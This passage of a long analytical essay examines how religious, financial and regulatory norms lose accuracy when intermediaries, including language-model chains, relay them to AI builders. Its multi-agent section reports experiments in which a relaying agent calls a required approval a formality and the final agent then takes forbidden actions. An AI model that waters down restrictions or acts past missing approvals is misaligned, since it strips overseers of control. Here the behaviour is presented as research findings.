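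The percentages are invented, and real errors are rarely independent. Two members of one committee may share a misunderstanding, and an intermediary who misreads a general rule will repeat the mistake in every case under that rule. If the committee in the invented office-assistant case takes "not for conversation" to mean a list of topics, the firm receives a consistent set of verdicts that is wrong wherever the two candidate readings differ, so consistency is poor evidence that a message was relayed correctly.

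The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, implies that if each person in the chain works only from the previous person's message, their version cannot contain more information about the original than the message they received. A firm can rewrite a committee's letter as a clear, well-organised policy, but the policy will contain no more information about the rabbi's intention than the letter did. Exact copying loses no information, so it helps to send the authority's own words along with any summary. The limit does not apply when someone in the chain has another source. For example, an intermediary who has read the rabbi's earlier rulings may recognise and correct an error in the letter.

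Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) applies a similar model to large firms. It assumes that only a fraction of a subordinate's work serves the superior's aims, and multiplies that fraction down the levels of the hierarchy. If each level delivers 90%, 53% remains after six steps. This is lower than the 63% in the table because a second error can accidentally correct a wrong verdict, but later levels cannot recover wasted effort. Williamson called this effect control loss and used it to explain why firms do not grow without limit, since a bigger firm needs more levels.

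The same model may explain why authorities put up with intermediaries. With fewer levels, less is lost, but each person at the top has to deal with more people below. A rabbi who dismissed his committee would have to answer every phone company and filter company himself.

### Interpreters and relatives in hospitals

Medical interpreters are among the few intermediaries whose work researchers have checked sentence by sentence. In *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters*, Flores, Laws and colleagues (2003) recorded 13 visits to a children's clinic that involved interpreting between English and Spanish. Professional hospital interpreters worked at six of the visits. At the others, whoever was available interpreted, including nurses, social workers and, in one case, the patient's 11-year-old sibling.

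The researchers counted 396 errors, about 31 per visit. Omissions made up 52%. Another 16% were cases of "false fluency", in which the interpreter used a wrong or non-existent word, and 13% were substitutions. In 10% of the errors, interpreters gave their own views as if they were the speaker's, and in 8% they added something. The researchers judged that 63% of the errors could have affected the child's treatment. One interpreter left out a question about drug allergies. Another told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears. A third interpreter said a cream meant for a rash on the face should go on the whole body.

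This count includes omissions, additions and changes of meaning. It has no separate category for false precision, perhaps because doctors already give exact doses and times. An interpreter has little need to invent a number, unlike a firm that has to turn "not for conversation" into software.

In another study in 2012, Flores and colleagues recorded 1,884 errors across 57 visits to two emergency departments, comparing professional interpreters, untrained interpreters and no interpreter. The share of errors with possible consequences was 12% with professionals, 22% with untrained interpreters and 20% with no interpreter, so on this measure untrained interpreters were no better than none. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made far fewer errors than those with less, and only 2% of their errors were potentially harmful, compared with 12% for the less trained. Years of experience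 made no significant difference.

This last finding matters when a builder chooses an intermediary. An activist who has dealt with phone companies for 15 years has experience, but perhaps nobody has ever told him when he got a message wrong. The hospital figures can't be used for p in the formula, because they count errors per visit, not per verdict. They also describe interpreters, who repeat each sentence within seconds. A committee hears a discussion and writes a letter about it later, so it has more opportunity to leave things out.

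Hospitals regularly ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted. These surrogates must predict the answer because they have no message to repeat. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said whether they would accept a treatment in a hypothetical situation, and their relatives, or others who would decide for them, tried to predict the answer. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the surrogate or had discussed their wishes with the surrogate beforehand.

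An accuracy of 68% is discouraging, because these surrogates were mostly close family answering yes or no questions. By comparison, if every relay passed on 90% of verdicts correctly, a ruling relayed four times would still be right about 70% of the time. On those assumptions, a builder would do slightly better with a fourth-hand ruling than with a surrogate as accurate as a relative. A religious scholar may be a more accurate surrogate than a relative, because an authority leaves published rulings and most patients do not. But the scholar may know the authority only through published work.

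In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001) asked relatives what a parent or partner would want and what they would want themselves. The relatives' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's. They knew a good deal about that person, but they used their own wishes as a guide when they didn't know the answer.

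### How intermediaries fill the gaps

People who pass on an incomplete message do much the same. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed this in 1932 by having each person redraw the previous person's picture from memory. A stylised Egyptian owl gradually turned into an ordinary cat, because each person remembered the unfamiliar shape imperfectly and unintentionally completed it with something familiar.

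Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the mathematics of such chains. Each learner starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible rules before seeing any evidence. The learner updates those probabilities using examples from the previous learner, picks a rule at random in proportion to the updated probabilities, and produces examples for the next learner. If all the learners share the same prior and nobody goes back to the original examples, then in the long run the chance that a learner holds a given rule equals the probability that learners gave it before they saw any evidence.

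When learners who think alike each learn from the previous one's examples, the chain drifts toward their prior, which is what they expected before seeing any examples. Each incomplete set of examples weakens the first learner's influence. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there, because examples from somebody who thinks as you do will, on average, leave your expectations where they were. Giving every learner more examples slows the drift but does not change where the chain ends.

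Suppose everyone who handles the rabbi's sentence about the office assistant starts out thinking there is a 70% chance that a religious filter means a list of banned topics, a 20% chance that it means a ban on open-ended conversation, and a 10% chance that it means a licensing rule. If they behave like the learners in the model, after enough handovers the firm will end up with a list of topics about 70% of the time, even if the rabbi meant to ban open-ended conversation. The firm's engineers will also find the list plausible, because it is what they expected. A requirement that surprises them is in this respect more reassuring than an expected one, although it can also be a mistake.

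Experiments with people have produced similar results. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky had volunteers learn how one quantity depended on another, then used each person's answers to teach the next. The chains began with different relationships, including a random one, but within nine people most chains had settled on the simple rule that the two quantities rise together.

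Members of real chains, unlike those in the model, do not all share the same prior, which helps. Committee members who have studied with the rabbi for years have expectations much closer to his and will often fill a gap correctly. The people who handle the message last, such as a product manager or an engineer, usually know the community least, but they turn the message into a specification, so their assumptions can replace those of people who knew better. If a gap has to be filled, somebody close to the authority should fill it and say what they added.

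### When language models carry the message

Language models may take over some of these handovers. A committee can use one to translate or summarise a ruling, and agents inside a system can pass instructions to each other. Researchers have therefore begun to test chains of models, which are also cheaper to run than chains of people.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 model calls, each receiving only the previous output. It used six models, now old, and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. It measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. To detect an *attractor*, a value to which texts drift from different starting points, it fitted a line predicting the final value from the initial one. A flat line means the initial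 value hardly affects the final one. More open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell rapidly to nearly zero.

An attractor resembles a prior, but Perez and colleagues define it only by where the texts end up, without assuming that models have human-like beliefs. They measured style, not whether a rule survived, but readers can judge from style how serious a ruling is. Several of the Haredi letters about AI refer to heresy and abominations, and a summary that dropped this language might make an absolute ban sound like advice.

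Facts can also change when text is relayed. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the fine had gone to a bus. After 50, the bus was receiving compensation, and by the end a small car was receiving it for a collision with a rock that also caused an explosion, though every version read like a normal news item.

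Factual accuracy fell roughly two to five times as fast when text was translated through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues attribute such differences to how closely a language resembles English and how much of it the model saw in training. If that is right, rulings in Yiddish or an Indigenous language would be at greater risk of error than rulings in Spanish. Current models translate much better, and few rulings will go through 100 translations, so the experiment is better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of how often they will occur.

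Stricter instructions reduced the distortion in that experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a related result from a telephone game in which an earlier team had told the agents to transmit information "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the meaning drifted significantly faster. Asking for accuracy is therefore worthwhile, but it does not specify which part of a message matters.

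Later models still make mistakes when they handle a document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make a complex edit to a document and then undo it, ten times in a row. The three best models, which were current in early 2026, had corrupted about 25% of the content by the end. The errors were few but severe, so someone who checked a few passages could easily have missed them. The task was professional editing, not relaying norms.

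The results also cast some doubt on the relay formula, which predicts the accuracy of a whole chain from the accuracy of one step. OpenAI's GPT 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after the first edit and its reversal, at 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100. After all ten rounds, GPT 5 fell to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 only to 64.1. A builder who wants to know how a chain performs should test the whole chain.

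### How a prohibition becomes a suggestion

A relayed message can also mention a requirement without presenting it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which one agent had correctly noticed that an action lacked a required approval. A second agent described the situation in a handoff note, and a third read the note and decided what to do. In one example, the second agent mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The third agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

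The restriction always survived when the note stated it directly. After notes were compressed through several simulated stages, 97.2% had weakened or lost the restriction, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Notes that left the approval for someone later in the chain to handle weakened the restriction less often (76.7% of cases) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8%). In this experiment, being vague about who should deal with a restriction did more harm than heavy summarising.

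Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to put restrictions under pressure, so these are not natural error rates. They also told the last agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, which partly explains why it went ahead. But many builders treat a committee's letter the same way because they have nothing else.

In one comparison, the last agent chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of cases when it worked from damaged notes. Adding a label that said the restriction was a reason to stop reduced this to zero. Naming the missing approval without the label reduced it only to 73.4%. A committee with room for one more sentence should probably use it to say whether the rule is binding rather than to give background.

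Sun and colleagues also left the damaged notes alone and told the last agent to check for authorisation before acting. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes were still defective. A builder who looked only at the system's behaviour would have concluded that the requirements had been relayed intact, and the next system to use the same notes might not have had that check.

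### Summaries of summaries

Part of the loss occurs because people and machines usually write each summary from the last. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated this from other causes using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents played it once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough room, since the designers had stated all of each game's rules within the same limit.

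All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after four games. When Liu gave each new agent the complete record of earlier games, the loss from changing agents disappeared. In another version, the agents still received only a short note, but its writer could read the full record. On the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models. Longer notes also helped. Telling the writers to revise the old note or list what they had confirmed did little.

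With one of the strongest models, a correct fact carried over from one note to the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Some rules became visible only over several games, and an agent that had seen only one game had no reason to record the details that would matter later.

A committee that receives rulings over several years is in a similar position. Suppose the rabbi permits a translation form, forbids a recipe chatbot and permits a tax calculator. Each secretary who summarises the file may record the latest verdict and drop the details of the earlier ones. Only somebody who has all three rulings can see that the permitted tools finish a task, while the forbidden one keeps the conversation going. Liu tested agents that had to discover a rule, and a secretary who only has to repeat one should find it easier. But in either case it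 takes little effort to keep the original rulings and write every new summary from them.

### What engineers found in a page of theology

A small study has tested the last handover, from a written account of a community's values to a design. For *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight theologians who specialise in Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society. They also interviewed eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation and little or no knowledge of that teaching. Everyone received a handout that described six principles with everyday examples. They then looked at seven designs for social media and five for language models, such as chatbots that do not pretend to be human, and said which they would use to put each principle into practice.

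The two groups agreed much of the time. Whenever the number choosing a design differed by three or more, more theologians than engineers had chosen it. The engineers gave a narrower version of the same answers. For the principle of human dignity, for example, all eight theologians chose social media feeds that explain their recommendations and let users change them, while only three engineers did. Six theologians and one engineer cited the user's agency to justify their social media choices for this principle, though the handout did not mention agency.

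In most cases the groups' reasons were most similar on points the handout covered and least similar on points it left out. This is encouraging for builders, because a short, clear text helped these engineers considerably. It also shows that builders are likely to miss what such a text omits, since the engineers had no way of knowing what was left out. But some of the differences concerned points that fit the handout. Seven theologians, compared with two engineers, connected solidarity with a model that works equally well in different languages, and the handout alone does not explain that gap.

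The study made omissions much easier to find than additions. All 12 designs came from earlier work in which members of the same team had set out to express Catholic Social Teaching, so the engineers had little chance to propose something the Church would reject. Conwill and colleagues also note that many of these values translate easily into secular American ones, so engineers who filled a gap with their own assumptions would often have been right. Engineers working from the Ger letter could not count on that, because the letter's objection to free conversation applies even when the conversation is harmless.

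Professional habits mattered as well as knowledge. One engineer said that a designer following a guiding principle can choose only one or two designs, "otherwise you're going to do it poorly". Her shorter list may have reflected her view of good engineering more than a narrow understanding of the principle.

The researchers also interviewed a historian of Catholic Social Teaching whom they had mistaken for a theologian, and left her choices out of the results. She understood the principles much as the theologians did, but for almost all of them she chose no design. She explained that historians learn to keep a text within its original context, while theologians treat it as a living set of ideas to apply. A builder who consulted only her would have had almost no designs to work from, instead of the several per principle that a theologian would have supplied.

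## Intermediaries with interests of their own

Interpreters and product owners mostly lose information by accident, but an intermediary who knows exactly what the authority wants may also withhold some of it because they want the system to turn out differently. Economists study this as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that the listener cannot check. Their results are mostly mathematical and usually concern a single number rather than a religious or legal norm, but they show that a vague message can come from someone who knows the precise answer.

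### A committee that wants the assistant slightly stricter

The basic model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). For the invented office assistant, strictness runs from 0, where the assistant will discuss anything, to 1, where it only fills in forms. The rabbi's ruling is a point on this scale. The committee knows which point, but the firm initially thinks every point equally likely. The firm wants to match the ruling, and its loss is the square of its error. The committee wants the assistant to be stricter than the ruling by b = 1/20, and the firm knows this.

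The firm cannot trust any exact number the committee reports. If it did, the committee would report 0.45 when the ruling was 0.40, and get the setting it prefers. If the firm expected this and subtracted 0.05, the committee would report 0.50, and the firm would have to subtract more.

The firm can believe a coarser report, in which the committee chooses between a few words that each cover an interval of the scale. The firm then sets the assistant at the middle of the reported interval. If the ruling falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the committee must be indifferent between the two settings, so the value it prefers must lie halfway between them. If the boundary is t and the intervals below and above it have lengths k and m, the two settings are t − k/2 and t + m/2, and their midpoint is t + (m − k)/4. The committee prefers t + b, so m − k = 4b. Each interval is therefore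 longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here.

If N intervals add up to 1, the shortest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 1/20, N(N − 1) must be less than 10, so the committee has at most three useful words. The intervals have lengths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53:

| Committee's message | Where the ruling lies | Firm's setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Relaxed" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
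| "Moderate" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Strict" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A committee with a ruling of 0.40 would prefer a setting of 0.45. If it answers "moderate", the setting is 0.30, which is 0.15 too low. If it answers "strict", the setting is 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The committee therefore answers "moderate", which is the truth, because its only possible exaggeration would put the setting further from the one it prefers.

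After hearing the message, the firm has an average squared error (the remaining variance) of 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing. Its typical error is therefore about 0.13 instead of 0.29. The message is well worth having, but a difference in aims of only 0.05 still leaves a typical error more than twice that size.

The committee can say less as b grows. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the thresholds for this version of the model: the third word disappears when b reaches 1/12, and the second when it reaches 1/4. The model also always permits a worse outcome, in which the firm ignores the committee and the committee has no reason to say anything meaningful. Both sides would do better with the three words, so economists usually assume that they use them. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors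 in the original proof of the underlying theorem, which still holds.

### What a vague rule can tell a builder

A vague rule might mean that the intermediary is careless, that the authority never decided the details, or, under the model, that the intermediary knows the details but has different aims. In the last case, the vagueness would be lopsided. A committee that leans towards strictness can be precise about permissions, since nobody suspects it of inventing them, but its prohibitions will be sweeping. If a committee names the permitted forms one by one and describes everything else as "dangerous", the firm has some reason to look for the rabbi's own words. This pattern is only a clue, because many religious rulings are written this way to begin with.

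If the firm presses the committee for a number, the committee can easily supply one, but the firm will learn no more from it than from the word "strict". This is another way to end up with false precision, which the intermediary introduces here because the firm asked for a number.

In the model, the committee's vagueness depends on how far its preferences differ from the firm's. A committee that agrees with the rabbi completely will still be vague if it thinks the firm wants to sell something 0.05 more permissive than he ordered. Some of the vagueness that builders complain about may therefore be a response to the builders' own commercial interests.

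The intermediary loses from this too. The committee's average squared error is the firm's plus b², or about 0.018. If it could commit to reporting the ruling exactly, its error would be only 0.0025. A committee that doesn't yet know what the rabbi will say should therefore welcome an arrangement that sends his written answer straight to the firm. It may change its mind once it has an answer it dislikes, so it is best to propose the arrangement before anyone asks the question.

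### When another intermediary helps

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) models a neutral mediator who hears the informed party in private and recommends a setting that the decision-maker can reject. A mediator who merely repeats or shortens the message adds nothing, because the informed party could have shortened it without help. The best mediator adds noise, sometimes making the lowest recommendation whatever the report was. This makes the effect of exaggerating less certain, so it is easier to get the informed party to reveal more. In this model, the extra honesty more than makes up for the information lost to the noise.

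Goltsman and colleagues also considered arbitration, in which the decision-maker promises in advance to accept the result. The best arbitration rule turns out to be simple: the informed party gets the setting it wants, up to a cap. In the office-assistant example, the firm would promise to use whatever figure the committee named, up to 0.95. The table gives the firm's average squared error, calculated from these results:

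| Difference in aims (b) | Useful words | Direct message | Best neutral mediator | Committee decides, up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |

When aims are close, the mediator hardly improves on a single direct message, and up to b = 1/8 two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the mediator. Above b = 1/2, neither conversation nor mediation achieves anything. Letting the committee decide reduces the error far more, but it makes the assistant 0.05 stricter than the rabbi intended on almost every ruling, and the assistant's users bear the consequences. The firm's promise to let the committee decide must also be credible, because the committee will start exaggerating again if the firm quietly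 relaxes the setting afterwards.

A rabbi is very unlikely to approve of a mediator who deliberately misreports some of his rulings, but noise can also come from an intermediary with ordinary interests. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that for any difference in aims between the informed party and the decision-maker, some self-interested mediator serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one.

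The formulas in the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) give the following example. Suppose the committee wants the assistant 0.3 stricter than the firm does, so the firm can't believe anything the committee says directly. The committee's messages instead pass through a consultant who wants the assistant 0.1 more lenient than the firm does. The committee tells the consultant "relaxed" if the ruling is below 0.2 and "strict" otherwise. The consultant always passes on "relaxed", but changes "strict" to "relaxed" three times in eight. The firm sets the assistant to 0.4 when it hears "relaxed" and 0.6 when it hears "strict", and nobody can gain by behaving differently. The firm's error falls from 0.083 to 0.073, even though 60% of the "relaxed" messages it receives began as "strict".

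Ambrus and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about the consultant's aims has nearly the same effect as having the consultant toss a coin, because the firm cannot tell whether the consultant would soften the message. But a builder would need to know everyone's aims quite accurately to set this up deliberately, and the gain is small.

Without such unpredictability, adding people to a chain never helps. The main paper, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada's *Hierarchical cheap talk* (2013), proves this for *pure* equilibria, in which nobody randomises. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference, and a more biased intermediary lets less information through. Coarse messages still survive well. In the three-word example, a second intermediary who wanted to change "moderate" to "strict" would have to accept a jump from 0.30 to 0.73. Anyone whose aims differ from the firm's by less than about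 0.12, in either direction, would pass on all three words unchanged. Deliberate distortion therefore need not build up at every step as random errors do, and one badly biased person can matter more than several slightly biased ones.

There is a little experimental evidence in addition to the proofs. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) cites a laboratory experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which mediation led senders to reveal more and left receivers better off.

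### Rulings that can be checked

The model's most important assumption is that the firm cannot check what it hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older approach in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A committee holding a signed ruling is close to that second situation. If the firm knows that the rabbi has answered in writing, a committee that leans towards strictness will show a strict answer. If the committee shows nothing, the firm can infer that the answer was lenient, so a committee with a moderately strict answer will want to show that too. By the same reasoning, the committee should disclose every answer except the most lenient. The argument fails if the firm does not know that an answer exists, so a builder should ask whether there is a written ruling even if it is unlikely to be shown one.

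Intermediaries may also have reasons not to lie. A committee member who misquotes a rabbi risks disgrace if the rabbi finds out, and may consider lying a sin in any case. Many intermediaries are probably more honest than the model assumes.

The model also describes a single exchange, but phone companies have dealt with the kosher phone committee for two decades. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), the sender and receiver meet repeatedly and can punish each other for bad behaviour. The receiver does worse as their aims diverge, but always better than with no useful communication, however far apart those aims are. A builder who hires a new go-between for each product gives up this advantage of repeated dealings.

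Builders seldom know an intermediary's aims precisely. Jain and Roy report that economists have found this uncertainty can help the listener, because an honest adviser and a biased one may send the same message. But the uncertainty also makes vague messages harder to interpret, since builders cannot calculate which intervals the words cover.

What the builder says can also change the intermediary's aims. In Jain and Roy's example, a regional manager wants a bigger factory than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. Good news about demand makes her less believable on a separate subject, local conditions. In one case, telling her everything about demand would let her draw five distinctions about local conditions if demand were weak and none if it were strong, and headquarters does better by commissioning a less revealing study. Similarly, a frightening description of an AI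 product could make a committee want the product to be stricter, which would make the committee's account of the ruling less informative. The builder cannot solve this by revealing less, because the authority needs the description to make a ruling.

A single scale of strictness is also a simplification, because the three candidate readings of "not for conversation" differ in kind. A committee might agree with the rabbi about chat but not about licences. *When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2025) finds that with more than two possible actions, even people with directly opposed preferences can sometimes exchange useful information. So a builder should not assume that an intermediary's reports are worthless just because the two disagree.

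### Brokers who live off the gap

Economists treat an intermediary's aims as given, but anthropologists, who call such people brokers, have studied how the work shapes those aims. In *The Javanese Kijaji* (1960), Clifford Geertz described Muslim teachers in rural Java after Indonesian independence. Urban nationalist leaders and villagers barely understood each other. Geertz thought the country could hold together only if some people could "translate" the new state's abstract ideology into village terms and explain the villagers' fears to the leaders.

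The role also changed the teachers. *Brokerage, Intermediation, Translation* (Hönke and Müller, 2018) summarises Geertz as saying that a kijaji's local standing had rested on his ties to Mecca and the wider Islamic world, and that the rise of the state turned him from a healer and mystic into an amateur politician. Some teachers reject Geertz's view of them. NU Online's *'Kiai was not translating modernity into Indonesia'* (2017) quotes Ahmad Suyuthi, a local leader of the Muslim organisation Nahdlatul Ulama, who thought Geertz was too pessimistic about whether the teachers and their schools could keep up with modern life.

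Later anthropologists judged brokers more harshly. *Brokers as Assemblers* (Koster and van Leynseele, 2018) quotes Jeremy Boissevain's 1974 description of the broker as a "professional manipulator of people and information" who works for profit. Brokers gain power because neither side can get what it wants without them, and they may demand money or political support in return for access. Their interest may then have nothing to do with strictness. An intermediary whose position depends on the authority and the builder not talking directly has a reason to keep them apart, and might discourage written questions or paraphrase a ruling instead of forwarding it.

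David Lewis and David Mosse's collection *Development Brokers and Translators* (2006) studies the people who connect aid agencies with the communities they fund. Its contributors are anthropologists who had worked in development themselves. Hönke and Müller quote Lewis and Mosse's argument that aid projects "become real through the work of generating and translating interests". On this view, brokers help shape what each side wants as well as carrying messages between them. They also recruit supporters and find a description of the project that everyone can accept. Brokers may distort the resulting cooperation, but it might not happen at all without them.

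A committee that explains a chatbot to a rabbi chooses which features to mention, and may suggest the wording of his answer. The firm could then receive an exact copy of a ruling that the committee had shaped. This is a serious objection to the economists' model, in which the ruling exists before the intermediary speaks. The firm would learn more about the committee's influence by reading the question put to the rabbi than by rereading his answer.

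De Jong, Berenschot and colleagues (2023), in *Agents of order?*, compared studies of brokers from several countries. Most brokers won something for the poor or marginal groups they represented, but rarely changed the system that kept those groups marginal. Communities gained more where several brokers operated and where the brokers had strong ties to the people they served. A single committee with exclusive contracts, like the one for kosher phones, can meet only the second of these conditions.

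Brokers also attract suspicion whatever they do. Koster and van Leynseele describe them as vulnerable to accusations of dishonesty and disloyalty because they stand between groups without belonging wholly to either. Amirali (2025), in *Brokerage in Markets*, goes further, treating brokers' moral ambiguity as necessary for an agricultural market to work. So a builder who hears that both sides distrust a go-between learns little about whether the go-between's messages are accurate.

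### Shariah boards in Islamic finance

In Islamic finance, the builder pays the people who interpret the norm. Islamic law forbids interest, so Islamic banks offer products based on sale, lease or shared ownership. Unlike the phone committee, the religious scholars who bring these norms to the product designers are paid by the bank, which usually retains a board of them to decide whether each product complies.

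Critics accuse banks of "fatwa shopping", or looking for scholars who will approve what the bank wants to sell. If strict scholars receive fewer appointments, the boards will become more lenient even if every member gives an honest opinion. In the model, the intermediary is now biased towards leniency, which reverses the pattern. A refusal from such a board is credible and can be specific, while an approval is less informative.

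Two episodes support the charge. In 2007 Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani scholar who chaired the religious board of the industry's main standards body, said that about 85% of *sukuk*, the Islamic equivalent of bonds, did not comply with Islamic law. Many contained a promise to buy back the underlying assets at face value, which made them resemble ordinary loans. Scholars paid by the issuers had approved these *sukuk*. In 2009 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of scholars from many Muslim countries, ruled against organised *tawarruq*, in which a customer buys a commodity from the bank on credit and the bank immediately sells it for the customer at a lower cash price, leaving the customer with cash and a larger debt. Many banks continued to offer *tawarruq* with their religious boards' approval.

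Neither episode proves that money bought the approvals. Usmani made a statement that embarrassed the whole industry even though he advised banks himself. Scholars also disagreed about such contracts long before Islamic banks existed, and Malaysian scholars accepted some sales of debt that most scholars in the Gulf rejected. Sunni Islam has no single authority that could settle the matter, so nobody can measure how far a board has departed from an authoritative verdict.

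The concentration of board seats is also ambiguous. Around 2010 the consultancy Funds@Work counted more than 1,100 seats and found that 20 scholars held over half of them. A scholar with dozens of paid positions has a lot of income to protect. But few scholars understood both Islamic law and complex financial contracts, which could also explain the concentration, and a famous scholar has the most reputation to lose. The best evidence that banks shop for lenient scholars would be a record of which scholars a bank approached and which products they refused, but banks have little reason to publish one.

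The standards body that Usmani advised, the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI) in Bahrain, tries to limit the bank's influence. Its governance standard calls for at least three scholars on each board. Shareholders, not managers, appoint and dismiss them, and the board reports publicly each year on whether the bank has complied. AAOIFI also publishes detailed standards for types of contract, so outsiders can check a board's approval against a written text. These measures make leniency easier to see, but the bank still pays the scholars, and the standards are compulsory only where a regulator adopts them.

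Malaysia went further and created an authority, the Shariah Advisory Council at its central bank, whose rulings bind both Islamic banks and the courts. Council members may not sit on the banks' own committees, and no scholar may serve two Islamic banks at once. Once the council has ruled, a bank gains nothing by finding a more lenient scholar. The arrangement depends on the state's power to decide whose interpretation counts, and any mistake in the council's rulings affects every Islamic bank in the country.

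## Regulators that speak through standards bodies

In Malaysia, scholars who are barred from serving the banks decide what Islamic law requires of those banks. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, takes almost the opposite approach. It sets general requirements and leaves the technical details to private standards bodies, where employees of AI companies help write them.

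The authority is also harder to identify here than in a religious community. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the Act, national regulators enforce it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which standards to accept. If they disagree about what an article means, the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision, but only when a case reaches it.

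### From Article 14 to a checklist

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), ignore or override an output, and stop the system. The article also requires oversight to be effective and "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the legislators did not say how much is enough. A recruiter who glances at each ranking for two seconds can override it, but a court might not call that effective oversight.

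The Commission then wrote a *standardisation request* setting out the legal requirements for the drafters to cover. It sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight as one of ten subjects. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the request calls for standards that address risks common to AI systems in general, and the Commission's research centre wants sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. One text on human oversight therefore has to cover hiring, exam marking and border control.

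CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. More than 1,000 experts contribute through its five working groups and the national bodies, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, describes how one group handled the human oversight text. The editor answered members' comments in December 2025. Members had until 4 January to ask the group to reconsider those answers, and the group went through their requests on two days that month before sending the draft to the Commission. A single draft then covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, Luxembourg's official list, in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), showed three separate drafts.

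Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the human oversight draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows which topics JTC 21 added to the article. The last column below gives questions about hiring software that a text written for every sector is unlikely to settle.

| Article 14 | Topics in the draft | Probably left to the builder |
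|---|---|---|
| Overseers stay aware of automation bias | Awareness of the bias, and testing for it | How often recruiters may accept a bad ranking before the test counts as failed |
| Overseers can ignore, override or reverse an output | A separate function for each | Whether overriding takes one click or a written explanation |
| Overseers can stop the system | Moving the system to a safe state | What is safe when half the applicants have already had rejections |
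| Oversight fits the risk and context | Reaction times, and a choice of later review, intervention after an alert or continuous monitoring | Which to choose, and what sets off an alert |

The draft also has a section on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Such a provision is reasonable, since a system that blocks fraudulent payments in milliseconds cannot wait for a person. But the builder usually knows best whether intervention is feasible, and also benefits most if claims that it is infeasible are accepted easily.

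The builder writes the last text in the chain, a checklist for its own engineers, which is likely to be more precise than the law justifies. For example, a compliance team might decide that recruiters must open one application in ten, and the engineers would then treat that figure as law even though it appears nowhere in Article 14.

The checklist can also go out of date before the standard is finished. In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), issued a guide to human oversight for builders to use until the standards are ready. The guide refers builders to the combined draft, which JTC 21 has since split into three.

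### What following a standard gives the builder

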